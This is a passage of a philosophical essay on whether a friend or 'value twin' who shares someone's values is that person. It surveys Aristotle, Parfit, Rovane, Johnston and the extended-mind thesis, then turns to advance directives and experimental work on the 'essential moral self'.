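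Brink illustrates the idea of a friend as "another self" with a version of Parfit's divided brain case, in which he thinks the original person's interests continue in both of the people who inherit that person's psychology. Brink argues that friends who share experiences and influence each other's thinking are connected in the same way, though much more weakly. So concern for one's friends has the same kind of basis as concern for one's own future, and the two differ in degree.

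Whiting thinks that this encourages a "colonial" attitude to friends, by treating their lives as territory added to one's own. Brink replies that we can value a friend's good in its own right even if it is also part of ours. He also objects to Whiting's view. If I care about my friend because she is virtuous, I seem to care about her virtue rather than about her, and I should be willing to replace her with a more virtuous stranger. Whiting answers that we are better placed to encourage virtue in people we already know, and that friends' history of concern for each other gives them reasons to continue the friendship that they didn't have when they started it. Brink doubts that such practical advantages could support the depth of our concern for our friends.

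He ends by suggesting a compromise in which a shared history is itself a reason for special concern. The concern would be agent-relative, since it would be for *my* friend, but it wouldn't depend on treating her good as part of mine. Brink compares it to C. D. Broad's view that each of us has specially urgent duties to our own parents, children and fellow citizens, besides a general duty to help anyone we can.

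Suppose a friend goes through a bad time and loses the qualities that Mara first admired. Their shared history may explain why Mara finds it hard to leave, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that it can *justify* staying friends. Aristotle says in chapter 3 of Book 9 that if the friend can still be reformed, one should help her, which is a better act of friendship than giving her money. If she is beyond help, he sees nothing strange in ending the friendship. Even then, he thinks we should make some allowance for a former friend because of the shared history, unless great wickedness caused the break.

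These views have different implications for Mara's later self, who will think the clinic is a waste of a good house. If Whiting is right, Mara should care about that woman for whatever is good in her character, as she would care about anyone else. If Brink is right, it also matters how much psychological connection will remain between them after thirty years. But both views are about how much Mara should care what happens to the older woman, and she can care a great deal about her while rejecting her opinion of the clinic.

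In "Trusting First and Second Selves", Whiting argues that a willingness to distrust is a mark of a healthy relationship, both with friends and with oneself. We couldn't reason without relying heavily on what we thought earlier, or carry out a joint project without relying on our partners. But people have blind spots, and Whiting sees no reason to exempt ourselves or our friends from doubt.

### Pooling two lives

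Some philosophers think that people who are very close form a new unit. In *The Examined Life* (1989), Robert Nozick proposed that two people in love form a "we". They pool their well-being, so that when something good or bad happens to one, it also happens to the other. They also pool their autonomy, because each gives up the right to make certain decisions alone. If one is offered a job in another city, for example, they must decide together whether to move.

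Nancy Sherman finds a similar ideal in Aristotle. On her reading, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, friends feel pride and shame on each other's behalf and work out together how best to live. They share values because they reached them together, and they share responsibility for the results of decisions they make together. This gives an answer to the problem of the stranger, who has the same values but took no part in the deliberation.

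The usual objection is that a union of this kind destroys the autonomy that the two people are supposed to share. Being autonomous means running one's own life, and if every decision belongs to the pair, neither person does that any longer. Pooled savings are different, because each person can still identify what she put in. Complete pooling would also leave no room for generosity, because neither person could give up her own good for the other's if they had only one good between them.

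A defender of union can reply that the pooling is partial and that both people agree to it. Marilyn Friedman suggests the model of a federation, in which the members create a third entity but keep some independence. A couple might decide together where to live while each still chooses her own work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the idea as promising but undeveloped. The model answers the objection, but it weakens the claim that the two have become one. If Mara and her friend have agreed to run the clinic together, the friend has a right to a say in choosing the site, but she can only offer advice about Mara's house.

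The difference matters most when one friend interferes with the other for her own good. *Moral Issues in Friendship*, a 1991 dissertation, argues that if we value the unity between close friends, we must revise some common moral ideas, particularly about paternalism. Suppose the friend thinks Mara is about to make a mistake and hides the deed of sale. If Mara had arranged for someone to keep the deed from her during a fever, she would have no complaint. Without such an arrangement, she can reasonably object that the friend had no right to hide it. That objection would make little sense if the two women were literally one agent, which is a good reason not to take talk of union literally.

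### Friends who are not alike

Dean Cocking and Jeanette Kennett (1998) argue that accounts based on mirroring misunderstand friendship. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they object that close friends can be very different, and that although friends tend to become more alike, this is an effect of friendship and not part of what it is.

Aristotle's defenders can reply that he doesn't require likeness in everything. He allows friendships between a father and son, or between a ruler and someone he rules, who differ in age, power and experience. Friends need to agree about what makes a life good. If one of two childhood friends "remained a child in intellect" while the other grew up, they would no longer enjoy or dislike the same things, and Aristotle thinks they couldn't share a life. This reply works better for values than for tastes. Mara's friend could hate music and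 love mountains without being any less her friend, but if the friend didn't care whether the people of the valley lived or died, Mara would have good reason to wonder what they had in common.

Cocking and Kennett also object that a mirror only shows people what they are like, whereas friends change each other. This is a serious problem for Cooper's version, but less so for Carreras and Kim, who think that Aristotle's friends shape each other. Someone who accepts this reading can agree with Cocking and Kennett that likeness often comes from friendship, and add that this is how a friend becomes another self.

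In Cocking and Kennett's own account, friends are open to being "directed" and "interpreted" by each other. Someone with no interest in opera may go because her friend suggests it, and come to love it through her friend's enthusiasm. She may also learn from her friend that she is tenacious, or comically strict about fairness, and begin to see herself differently. On this account, the friend's influence comes before the shared values and helps to produce them.

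The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty for this account. If people passively accept whatever direction their friends give, they give up their autonomy. If they accept it only when they can see that the opera is good or the description accurate, they might as well accept it from a teacher or a stranger. A possible answer is that friendship gives us some reason, but not a conclusive one, to be open to a friend's influence. In that case Mara ought to give her friend's enthusiasm for a site a fair hearing because it is her friend's. That gives her a reason to go and look at the site, but it doesn't make the site any more likely to be dry.

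Being open to a friend's interpretation can also lead someone astray. Carreras's later paper "Amicably Deceived" (2016) rejects the widely held view that good friendship essentially promotes self-knowledge, according to its abstract on PhilPeople. Carreras argues that the possibility that friendship might give us false beliefs about ourselves is part of its nature and value. If Mara's friend has admired her tenacity for thirty years, they may both fail to notice that she is just being stubborn about the clinic.

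## Whether sharing someone's values could make an agent that person

Aristotle probably didn't mean that a friend is literally the same individual as oneself, but there is a short argument for saying this of any value twin:

1. My values make me who I am.
2. This agent has my values.
3. So this agent is me.

### Two meanings of "who I am"

Many people would accept the first premise about themselves. If Mara says that caring about the valley is part of who she is, she is probably right, but she is answering "Who am I?" in a special sense. *What makes me the person I am* contrasts this question with that of someone who points to a woman at a ceremony and asks "Who is she?" He usually wants to know her role, and the right answer depends on his purpose. Someone who asks "Who am I?" in the special sense wants to know which of her properties determine her purposes in the first place, and her values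 are obvious candidates.

An answer of this kind describes a character, and several individuals can fit the same description, just as several cakes can be made from the same recipe. But the argument's conclusion is about which individual an agent is. To support it, the first premise would have to mean that anyone with exactly Mara's values is Mara. The argument seems convincing because "who I am" means her character in the premise and the individual in the conclusion.

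The first premise is false if read in the way the argument requires. The friend and the inorganic being both have Mara's values, so both would be Mara, and therefore the same person. But they are not the same person, because only the friend had a childhood.

Someone might reply that a value twin becomes Mara only after the original Mara has died. Bernard Williams raised a problem for ideas of this kind, and Parfit discusses it. If one man alive today could have the psychology of Guy Fawkes, who died centuries ago, then two men could. They can't both be Fawkes, because then they would be the same person. We could add that a twin counts as Mara only if Mara has no other twin. But then whether the friend becomes Mara could depend on the values of a stranger neither woman has met.

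The first premise might instead mean that Mara couldn't exist without her values. Even if that is true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because having her values could be necessary for being Mara without being sufficient. Being a widow requires having married, for example, but most people who have married aren't widows. If a value twin is Mara, it must be because of something in addition to its values.

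### Bodies and animals

According to animalists, Mara is a human organism and exists for as long as that organism does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the main argument for this. Mara was once an infant and before that a fetus, and after an accident she might be in a permanent vegetative state. If so, being a person is like being a teenager, a stage she entered and may outlive. As a fetus, Mara had no values, so having certain values can't be what makes her the individual she is. The duplicate and the friend are different organisms from Mara, and the inorganic being isn't an organism, so none of them is Mara. Someone who thinks Mara is her body, alive or dead, will reach the same conclusion.

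In the best-known objection to animalism, surgeons move Mara's cerebrum, the part of the brain that supports her memories and character, into another living body and keep the rest of her organism alive. The woman who wakes up remembers Mara's life and asks about the clinic. Most people think she is Mara. Animalists have to say that Mara is the unconscious organism left behind and that the woman who wakes up is mistaken about who she is. David DeGrazia, who defends a biological view, admits this is a difficulty but replies that biological and psychological continuity hardly ever separate in the world as we know it. Even if the objection succeeds, it doesn't support the claim that the friend is Mara, because the transplant recipient has Mara's memories and plans as well as her values, and got them from Mara's own brain.

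Could Mara come to be made of something else? Matthew Van Cleave's textbook chapter *Personal identity* describes a wooden ship that has sailed for a hundred years while its owners replaced every part. People are inclined to call it the same ship because they have used it continually and kept its name. If engineers gradually replaced Mara's cells with inorganic parts, someone who thinks that bodies are like ships could say that she survived. An animalist can accept that she would survive getting an artificial hip or a pacemaker, but not that she would survive if nothing living remained, because there would no longer be an organism.

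This case differs from that of the inorganic adviser, which was never made of flesh and didn't develop out of Mara. Even if a person can survive a change of substance, it doesn't follow that a being made of another substance is that person.

A large gain in ability is easier for an animalist to accept. If Mara took a drug that let her master hydrology in a week, she would be the same organism with a better memory. She has already survived a larger gain, because she was once a baby who couldn't speak.

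### Psychological continuity

Byrne explains in *Boston Review* that Locke became interested in personal identity because he believed in a Christian afterlife but doubted that immaterial souls carry people there. Locke's view allows a person to have quite a different body at the resurrection. Readers usually take his view to mean that a later person is Mara if she remembers Mara's thoughts and experiences. Locke even said that if someone's little finger were cut off and his consciousness went with it, the self would go with the finger.

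Thomas Reid objected with the story of a boy who steals apples, becomes an officer who captures an enemy flag, and later becomes a general. The officer remembers stealing the apples, and the general remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the apples. If memory makes someone the same person over time, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, so the general is the boy. But the general doesn't remember the theft, so by the same test he isn't the boy.

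Later followers of Locke answer this by requiring only a chain of overlapping links. Parfit calls two people at different times psychologically *connected* if direct links hold between them, such as a memory of an experience or an intention that leads to an action. They are *continuous* if a chain of such links joins them. The general is continuous with the boy through the officer, although few direct links may join the general and the boy.

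Joseph Butler objected instead that people can remember only their own experiences, so saying that Mara remembers an experience already assumes that it was hers. Sydney Shoemaker and Parfit therefore use a wider notion, quasi-memory. Mara quasi-remembers an experience if she seems to remember it, someone (Mara or anyone else) did have it, and her apparent memory depends on it in the way that ordinary memories depend on the experiences remembered.

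On the resulting view, a later person is Mara if she is continuous with Mara and nobody else is. Continuity requires a chain in which each step contains a significant number of direct links, such as memories, lasting desires and similarities of character. Values therefore count, but they are only some of the links. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical volunteer who receives an implanted memory of someone else's walk in Antarctica. That one link wouldn't make the volunteer the person who walked there, just as a love of the valley wouldn't turn the friend into Mara.

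The links also need the right kind of cause. Williams objected that a psychological view makes it hard to distinguish being the same person from being exactly similar, and Parfit replied that the causal requirement distinguishes them. If the inorganic being came to its values without any contact with Mara, it is merely similar to her. The friend may owe some of her values to Mara's influence, so the two women aren't causally separate in the same way. But far fewer links join them than will join Mara to the woman who wakes in Mara's bed tomorrow.

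The duplicate has all the links, and the scanner that recorded Mara's condition is at least part of their cause. It isn't Mara because the woman in the "in" box is also continuous with her. Moore and Gottlieb, in *Never forget where you came from*, describe the other kind of machine familiar from science fiction, which destroys the traveller's body while scanning it and builds an exact copy at the destination. No one else is continuous with that traveller, so the copy is the traveller if scanning is the right kind of cause.

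Nothing here rules out a change of substance, as long as the links survive it. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith doubts that they would. In a passage that Moore and Gottlieb quote, he agrees that minds exist in patterns of activity, but says that these patterns depend on a particular physical and biological basis and are less "portable" than people suppose. If he is right, engineers who replaced Mara's brain with silicon might produce something that talked like her but didn't have her mind. That would limit the changes Mara could survive, but it wouldn't show that her identity consists in her biology.

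It matters how a person gains an ability. If Mara learns to read river records, she keeps her memories and plans. A treatment that made her a brilliant hydrologist by overwriting most of her memories and habits would break many of her links to her earlier self, even if it left her values unchanged.

### Fission and relation R

Requiring that nobody else be continuous with Mara seems to give other people too much influence over whether she survives. Parfit's case of the divided brain, in which each half goes into a new body, is meant to show that this influence doesn't matter. The original person cannot be just one of the recipients, because nothing makes him one of them and not the other. Parfit also questions whether he could be both of them together, because if they fought a duel, there would seem to be three people fighting, one on each side and one on both.

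The remaining possibility is that he is neither. Parfit thinks we can accept this, but that the man would be wrong to regard the operation as death. A person can lose his identity by multiplying, and to treat this as dying is, in Parfit's words, "to confuse nought with two". He compares the man to someone who thinks a drug that would double his years of life would kill him. After the operation the man still has years to live, but the extra years run at the same time instead of one after the other.

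In his later work, Parfit used "relation R" for psychological connectedness and continuity with the right kind of cause, and argued that R is what matters in survival. He suggested that we could call anyone with enough direct connections to Mara one of her future selves, which gives "second self" a fairly exact meaning. When Mara steps into the copying machine, both women who wake up are her future selves. They can share a past self without being the same self as each other, so the problem of the two twins doesn't arise.

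The two women are more like two branches of a tree than each other's future selves, because continuity in Parfit's 1971 sense runs in only one direction of time. Parfit later discussed a case called the Branch Line, in which someone who has already been copied learns that he will soon die while his copy lives on. Moore and Gottlieb take the case to show that there can be future people who are not me, but about whom I have just as much reason to be specially concerned.

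None of this applies to the friend, because R requires more than agreement in values, and she and Mara have lived separate lives. But Parfit's discussion of fusion suggests one way her values would matter. Suppose two people grow together into a single person who quasi-remembers both lives. If one of them loves red hair and votes Conservative and the other hates it and votes Labour, the result will be a floating voter with no opinion about red hair. Parfit thinks this is neither clearly survival nor clearly death. Mara would lose little of what she cares about by fusing with the friend, because few of their desires would cancel out. But the two of them would still have been separate people until they fused.

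David Lewis tried to keep the idea that identity matters by holding that there were also two people before the operation, who shared a body and all their thoughts until the surgeons separated them. Johnston (2024), in *Surviving Death, Again*, objects that the number of people in a room today would then depend on what surgeons do next year. He thinks the number should depend only on facts up to the present.

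Johnston also challenges Parfit. Suppose a traveller steps out of a receiving station on Mars, lonely and in despair. Johnston thinks we can't avoid asking whether that will be *my* loneliness and *my* despair, and that the question has a plain answer. Parfit suspected that we demand an answer because we project our own concern onto the case. He thought some questions about personal identity are like asking whether England was the same nation after 1066, where we can know everything that happened and still have no answer. This is easier to believe about England than about a pain we may be about to feel, and for many people that is the main obstacle to accepting Parfit's view.

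### Rovane's account of a person

Carol Rovane's theory is more favourable to the second self. In *The Bounds of Agency* (1998), she starts from a conception of the ethical importance of persons that she thinks both egoists and Kantians could accept. Persons can engage with each other as agents, for example by giving each other reasons. Rovane argues that a commitment to overall rational unity makes this possible. An agent with this commitment tries to bring its beliefs and values together, resolve conflicts between them and do what is best in light of them all. The considerations it is committed to reconciling form its rational point of view, and for Rovane there is one person for each such point of view.

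Suppose Mara believes both that the site is dry and that it floods every spring. She has made a mistake and should give up one of these beliefs. If Mara believes the site is dry and her friend believes it floods, they disagree, but neither has contradicted herself. On this account, beliefs belong to the same person when a conflict between them is a mistake to correct rather than a disagreement, so a person need not be confined to one body. If the two women committed to pooling all their beliefs and values and settling every question together from that pool, a conflict between them would become a mistake for them to correct, and they would be one person with two bodies. Metapsychology's review of *The Bounds of Agency* adds that a single human being can also contain several persons, if parts of her pursue their own projects and are separately committed to rational unity.

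On Rovane's theory, value twins such as Mara and her friend are two persons because they reach their decisions separately, even though they care about the same things. A couple who started with different values could become one person if they committed themselves to working out everything together. Agreement in values would make this easier, but the commitment is what would unite them. If Mara and her friend did unite, they would both become parts of a new person, so the friend would not have become Mara.

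On this view, a person can be made of anything that can sustain the deliberation. Mara can gain abilities and remain the same person if her earlier commitments still guide her later decisions.

Rovane leaves consciousness out of her theory, which creates a difficulty. The review contrasts her with Locke, for whom a person was a phenomenological point of view, roughly a single view on experience from the inside. If the friend's half of the united person has toothache, Mara's half feels nothing. Much of people's special concern for their own future is about what they will feel, so it is hard to see why forming one person in Rovane's sense should give Mara that concern about the friend's teeth. Rovane could reply that she is explaining what makes an agent one agent, and that concern about future pain needs another explanation. This reply is reasonable, but it means her theory provides less of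 a second self than it first seemed to.

### Johnston on concern and survival

Jennifer Whiting thought that concern for a future self helps make that self one's own. Johnston took a more radical view in *Surviving Death* (2010), reversing the usual order of explanation. On his view, the woman who wakes in Mara's bed tomorrow will be Mara because Mara is disposed to care about her in a special way.

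*The Incoherence of Denying My Death* (Brons, 2014) and Luper's *Review of Mark Johnston, Surviving Death* summarise the argument. The argument concerns two imagined communities, one whose members happily travel by a machine that destroys and rebuilds them, and another whose members regard the machine as an execution chamber. Each group might know all the evidence and still keep its attitude.

1. No neutral standard shows that one group is right and the other wrong, so we should treat each as right on its own terms.
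2. There is no hidden fact to settle the matter either, because facts about personal identity don't go beyond all possible evidence.
3. But it is incoherent to say that whether someone survives is merely relative to a point of view.
4. The best explanation is that survival depends on people's own dispositions. The members of the first community survive the journey because they are disposed to care about whoever arrives as they care about themselves. The members of the second community lack this disposition, and would die.

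On Johnston's account, a future person is Mara partly because of how Mara responds to that person's interests, just as, on some accounts, a surface is red partly because of how people respond to it. Johnston called people "Protean", after the shape-changing god Proteus. Mara identifies with someone, in his sense, if she is disposed to treat that person's future interests as default starting points in her practical reasoning. Most people do this only for themselves. An extremely good person would do it for everybody, so on this account she would live on after her death in the rest of humanity.

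She could do so without making everyone identical to everyone else. Johnston thought that different people could *constitute* the same person at different times, and that several could do so at once, much as a play can have several performances on one night. Luper notes that someone who wasn't good at all could survive in this way as his own clones, or as both people who result from fission.

Here too, sharing someone's values is neither sufficient nor necessary for being that person. The selfish Otto and his copy would describe their values in the same words, but Otto gives the copy's interests no weight, so he wouldn't survive as the copy. If Mara were good enough, she could survive in people who cared nothing for the valley. She could also survive as the inorganic being, whatever its material or intelligence, as long as she identified with its future interests.

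Johnston's reversal is hard to accept when concern is missing. A woman in deep and lasting despair might give her own future no weight. If a dentist is going to drill her tooth tomorrow without an anaesthetic, it seems that she will feel the pain whether or not she cares about it. On Johnston's 2010 view, it is unclear why the person in the dentist's chair would be her. We would ordinarily say that she *ought* to care because the pain will be hers, but this reverses the explanation if her caring is what makes it hers.

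Baker (2015) makes a related objection in *Selfless Persons*. Mara must already be able to think of herself as herself in order to count other people's interests as much as her own. Baker concludes that first-person perspectives are part of reality and can't exist in the wholly impersonal world that Johnston described. Luper raises the more practical doubt that hardly anyone is completely impartial, so on Johnston's view nearly all decent people would share the fate of the wicked.

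In *Conativism about Personal Identity*, Braddon-Mitchell and Miller place such views in a wider family of theories on which desires, behaviour or conventions help determine who is the same person as whom. Some of them appeal to private attitudes and others to public ones. On a public version, Mara's wish to live on as her duplicate might matter little until her neighbours treated the duplicate as Mara. That practice could rest on shared values or on something else, such as a family name.

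Johnston has since changed his mind. In his 2024 paper, he argues that any theory that reduces a person's survival to bodily or psychological connections has an ethical problem. Mara's life contains many shorter stretches that are very much like persons, such as the one from her twentieth birthday to her fortieth. If Mara matters morally because of what she is like from moment to moment, that stretch also matters while it lasts, and it gains nothing when she saves for her old age. Johnston thinks ethical life would become unworkable if we had to respect the conflicting interests of all these beings.

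His solution is that each of us is an "embodied will", a conscious being that values things and can act to secure them. The same will continues through a person's life, and this is a further fact beyond any continuity of body or mind. A value twin would be another will that valued the same things. But Johnston also thinks we need only *some* suitable body, so Mara could in principle survive in a different one. He admits that our usual ways of recognising people become unreliable in such cases. If someone with Mara's memories and values appeared in a new body, we might have no way to tell whether she was Mara or an exact imitation.

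### A copy of someone and a part of someone

We could also ask whether an adviser might be part of Mara rather than a second Mara. "The Extended Mind" (1998), by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, describes a man called Otto (unrelated to the selfish Otto of the copying machine) who has Alzheimer's disease and always carries a notebook in which he writes what he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address and goes there. A woman called Inga remembers the address and goes to the same museum. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address, and Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook. The notebook is reliably there and easy to consult, he automatically trusts what he finds in it, and he accepted the information when he wrote it down.

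If Clark and Chalmers are right, the notebook is part of Otto's mind even though it is nothing like him and has no values, whereas Mara's duplicate is like her in almost every way but is not part of her mind. If a prankster alters the address in the notebook, Otto has a false belief, but if somebody lies to the duplicate about the river, Mara's beliefs don't change. Critics such as Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reply that Otto only uses the notebook, and that being closely connected to a mind doesn't make something part of it. On either view, whether something is part of a person's mind doesn't depend on how much it resembles that person.

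An agent with its own judgment is a harder case than a notebook. Clark and Chalmers allow that, in an unusually interdependent couple, one partner's beliefs might do for the other what the notebook does for Otto. If the friend remembers the names of everyone in the valley and Mara accepts whatever name she supplies, then at most some of the friend's memories become part of Mara's thinking. The friend can also keep a name to herself because she thinks Mara would do something rash with it, which a notebook can't do. And taking advice requires being free to weigh and reject it, so the more automatically Mara accepts what the friend says, as Otto does with his notebook, the less the friend can serve as her adviser.

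Roelofs, in *Rational Agency without Self-Knowledge*, argues that agents can be parts of a larger agent. Roelofs adapts an example of Rovane's in which Alfie and Bettie become "hyper-married". They are so closely connected that they think "we" instead of "I", and each treats the two bodies much as other people treat their limbs. Philosophers have claimed that a rational agent needs the concept "I" to know what it is doing intentionally and to reflect on its own reasoning, among other things. Roelofs replies that "we" could serve the same purposes if the two were connected in the right ways. Rovane would say that the couple is now a single agent with two bodies, but Roelofs thinks that Alfie and Bettie would still be agents and that the couple would be one as well. Human minds might also consist of smaller agents without our knowing it.

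If Roelofs is right, an agent with its own judgment could be part of a larger one. But Alfie is part of the couple, not part of Bettie. Likewise, the inorganic being could be part of Mara only if she were the larger agent, whose thinking included both its judgments and those of the human being who grew up in the valley. Even then, it would only be a part of her, like her hand, and not Mara herself.

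The table sets out what follows on each view for value twins, and for Mara herself if she changed in substance or ability.

| View | Is a value twin Mara? | Could Mara survive a complete change of substance? | Could Mara survive a large gain in ability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily continuity | No, it has a different body | Perhaps, if the change is gradual | Yes |
| Animalism | No, it is a different organism or not an organism | Not if nothing living remains | Yes |
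| Psychological continuity | Not through shared values alone, and the duplicate isn't Mara while the original woman is alive | Yes, if enough links survive | Yes, if enough links survive |
| Parfit on what matters | No, but Mara may have as much reason to care about the duplicate as about herself | What matters could continue | What matters could continue |
| Rovane | No, but the two could unite to form a new person | Yes, if it can sustain her deliberation | Yes, if her commitments still guide her |
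| Johnston (2010) | A twin could be Mara in the future, if she identifies with its interests | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
| Johnston (2024) | No, it is a different will | Yes, in principle | Apparently yes |
| The extended mind | No, though parts of its memory might belong to her mind | Some of her mind may already be outside her body | Yes, and a notebook can provide a small one |

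## Whether a person who loses their values is still the same person

Sharing Mara's values doesn't make another agent Mara, but she might still need those values to remain herself. If she does, the woman who calls the clinic a waste of a good house is someone else. Parfit's fictional story about a marriage makes this idea tempting.

### The nineteenth-century Russian

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines a young Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will automatically give the land away and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, and tells her, "I regard my ideals as essential to me." If he loses them, he wants her to think that he has ceased to exist, and to regard her husband as only his "corrupted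 later self".

Years later the man inherits the land, no longer believes in socialism, and asks his wife to revoke the document. Ordinarily, someone who has received a promise can release the person who made it. So if he is still the man she made the promise to, it seems he can release her. If he is someone else, only the young socialist could release her, and he no longer exists. She concludes that she made her promise to the young man, and refuses to revoke the document.

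Beck (1989) explains in *Parfit and the Russians* why Parfit approves of the wife's refusal. Parfit thinks we can speak of a new self when the psychological links to the earlier one are weak enough. On his view, the wife is like someone who made a promise to a friend who has since died, and nobody is left who could release her from it.

Beck accepts this view of promising for the sake of argument, but thinks it doesn't give Parfit the result he wants. If promises belong to selves, one self can't bind another by promising. Yet the young man has tried to give away land that only his later self will inherit. He was entitled to give away whatever he inherited while he was still a socialist, but in that case he wouldn't have wanted to revoke the gift.

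The wife has also grown older. Beck supposes that about twenty years have passed, and points out that Parfit remembered very little of his own experiences from twenty years before he wrote his book. If those years have produced a new self in the husband, they have probably produced one in the wife, who can't be bound by an earlier self's promise. Perhaps she is still connected to that earlier self, but more weakly, and so keeps some of her obligation. But the husband has kept many of his memories, character traits and projects, and she made her promise to the whole man, not just to the socialist in him, so he should keep some of his right to release her. Beck says we can only guess whether the two cancel out.

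Even the marriage becomes doubtful, because the usual vows end with the death of either spouse. If the young man's change of ideals amounts to his death, his wife is now a widow, and the document says that only his wife can consent to revoke it. A couple could avoid this by also making their vows to each other's future selves. But they could not bind their *own* future selves, however they worded the vows, so Beck thinks that nobody who accepted Parfit's view could sincerely make a long-term promise.

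These objections show only that the wife can't defend her refusal by treating her husband as a new self while ignoring what the same reasoning implies about everyone else. She could instead argue that one man has made two conflicting requests, and that he made the first to guard against the second. Mara's arrangement to stop herself signing a deed during a fever is similar, except that the older Russian isn't ill. He may have become greedy, or he may have learned something about farming that made him doubt his plan. The wife would need to find out which, whereas she could ignore his reasons if he were another man.

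The young man also can't settle the matter by declaring his ideals essential to him, because the older man could say just as sincerely that they were a phase. Even if people's attitudes help determine who they are, we would need a reason to go by the younger man's attitude rather than the older man's.

### Advance directives and dementia

A similar conflict arises in medicine. In an advance directive, a person says how doctors should treat her if she becomes unable to decide for herself. Dementia can change what a person cares about as well as her ability to decide. Her surrogate, who makes decisions on her behalf, may then have to choose between the values in the directive and what the patient now seems to want.

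The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed such a case in *Life's Dominion* (1993). Margo has Alzheimer's disease, but she enjoys painting and reading and seems remarkably happy. Dworkin asks us to suppose that years earlier she signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. She now catches pneumonia, say, which antibiotics would probably cure.

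Dworkin distinguishes a person's "experiential" interests, in having enjoyable experiences, from her "critical" interests, in living the sort of life she thinks is good. Treatment would serve Margo's experiential interests. But she can no longer form an opinion about her life as a whole, so Dworkin thinks her earlier opinion still has authority. In his view, treating her against the directive would violate her autonomy, however much she is enjoying herself.

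Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied in 1995 that many people don't think about their lives this way. People who sign directives may also know little about what it is like to live with dementia, and once they have it, they can't reconsider based on what they find. Dresser gives much more weight to how the patient is doing now. In earlier work, she had drawn on Parfit to ask whether the person who signed a directive and the patient are always the same person.

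If a person who loses their values is no longer the same person, an advance directive looks like the young Russian's attempt to give away another self's land, because nobody has the authority to refuse antibiotics on a stranger's behalf. The Russian wanted his wife to treat his change of values as the end of his existence so that his earlier values would prevail. In Margo's case, the same idea takes away the earlier values' authority. Dworkin's argument therefore depends on Margo being the same person throughout.

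The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia's "Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics"* includes the objection that if advance directives don't apply to people who are "no longer themselves", they never apply. The objection seems too strong if the phrase refers to a change in values, since someone who is unconscious after an accident hasn't acquired new values. But much would still be at stake, because people often write directives with dementia in mind.

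Dresser's other arguments don't depend on identity. A surrogate could agree that Margo is the woman who signed the directive and still put her present happiness first, reasoning that she signed without knowing what her life would be like. Deciding that both sets of values are hers doesn't settle whether the earlier or the present ones should guide the surrogate.

### Which changes seem to make someone a different person

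The Russian thought that his ideals were essential to him, and psychologists have found that many people say something similar about moral character. *The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports five experiments. In the first, 148 Americans each read one version of a story about Jim, who needs new brain tissue after a car accident. Depending on the version, he wakes up unchanged, unable to recognise objects, without memories of his own life, without desires, or without a moral conscience. Participants then rated the statement "The transplant recipient is still Jim" from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree).

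People rated whether the man was still Jim on a scale where 4 was neutral and higher numbers meant stronger disagreement. The average rating was 2.3 when Jim was unchanged, 2.7 when he couldn't recognise objects, 3.7 when he had lost either his memories or his desires, and 4.8 when he had lost his conscience. So on average, people disagreed only mildly that the man without a conscience was still Jim.

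In Strohminger and Nichols's second experiment, 209 Americans imagined pills that each removed one of 62 traits, and rated the result from 0 per cent (the same person as before) to 100 per cent (completely different). The averages were 61 per cent for moral traits, 52 for other personality traits, 40 for desires and preferences, 39 for memories and 38 for perception. Knowing how to ride a bike and memories of commuting to work scored lowest. The other experiments tested what people think a soul would take with it into a new body and how they judge the mental changes of old age, and moral traits again mattered most. In *Essential moral self remains unchallenged*, Feldman and Wong (2025) report a successful replication that also included comparisons with ideology and religion.

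Much of what a person cares about for its own sake isn't moral, and in these experiments losing desires and preferences mattered about as much as losing memories. Going by these answers, Mara would change more if she stopped caring about sick people than if she stopped wanting a home of her own.

Some moral beliefs also seem to matter more to identity than others. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017), in *The Role of Moral Beliefs, Memories, and Preferences in Representations of Identity*, asked 103 adults how much they would change if a pill altered one thing about them. The average was 41 per cent for moral beliefs that almost everyone shares, such as whether murder is wrong. It was 36 per cent for memories, 35 for controversial moral beliefs, such as whether abortion is wrong, and 28 for preferences, such as a favourite colour. Participants gave similar answers about a stranger called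 Chris. The gap between shared moral beliefs and memories was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, so the experiment only weakly supports ranking morality above memory.

In two further experiments, Heiphetz and colleagues found that the more participants expected a change to affect someone's relationships, the more they thought it would change who that person was. This helped explain the difference between the two kinds of moral belief. Someone who decides that murder is acceptable will probably lose most of her friends, but someone who changes her mind about abortion may keep them. Mara's later self has lost her interest in the valley but not necessarily her conscience, so most people might think she has changed less than Jim.

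The direction of the change also matters. Psychologists use "true self" for what people regard as the deepest and most genuine part of someone. Strohminger and colleagues (2017) review evidence that people in different cultures think of the true self as morally good, whether their own or someone else's. Science Trends' *Do moral beliefs shape personalities in adults and adolescents* describes an experiment in which participants saw more change in people who had replaced a good moral belief with a bad one than in people who had done the reverse.

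Newman, Bloom and Knobe found in 2014 that people see a change as revealing someone's true self when it brings that person closer to the observer's own moral and political views. Chambers (2025) reports in *Successfully replicating positive evaluations of our "true selves"* that Lee and Feldman repeated two of the studies with a large online sample and found the same pattern in liberals and conservatives.

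This should worry the Russian's wife. A socialist who heard about her husband would tend to say that he had lost his true self, while another landowner might say that he had finally found it. Whether the man she married still exists can't depend on the politics of the person she asks. If she shares his old ideals, she has reason to distrust how natural it feels to think of him as gone.

### Similarity or identity

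In *Nothing Personal* (2018), Starmans and Bloom illustrate their objection to these experiments with a man called Bob, who is generous and kind to animals at 20 but later robs stores and kicks dogs. People may call the older Bob a different person because he is so unlike the young Bob, while still thinking that he is the one who changed.

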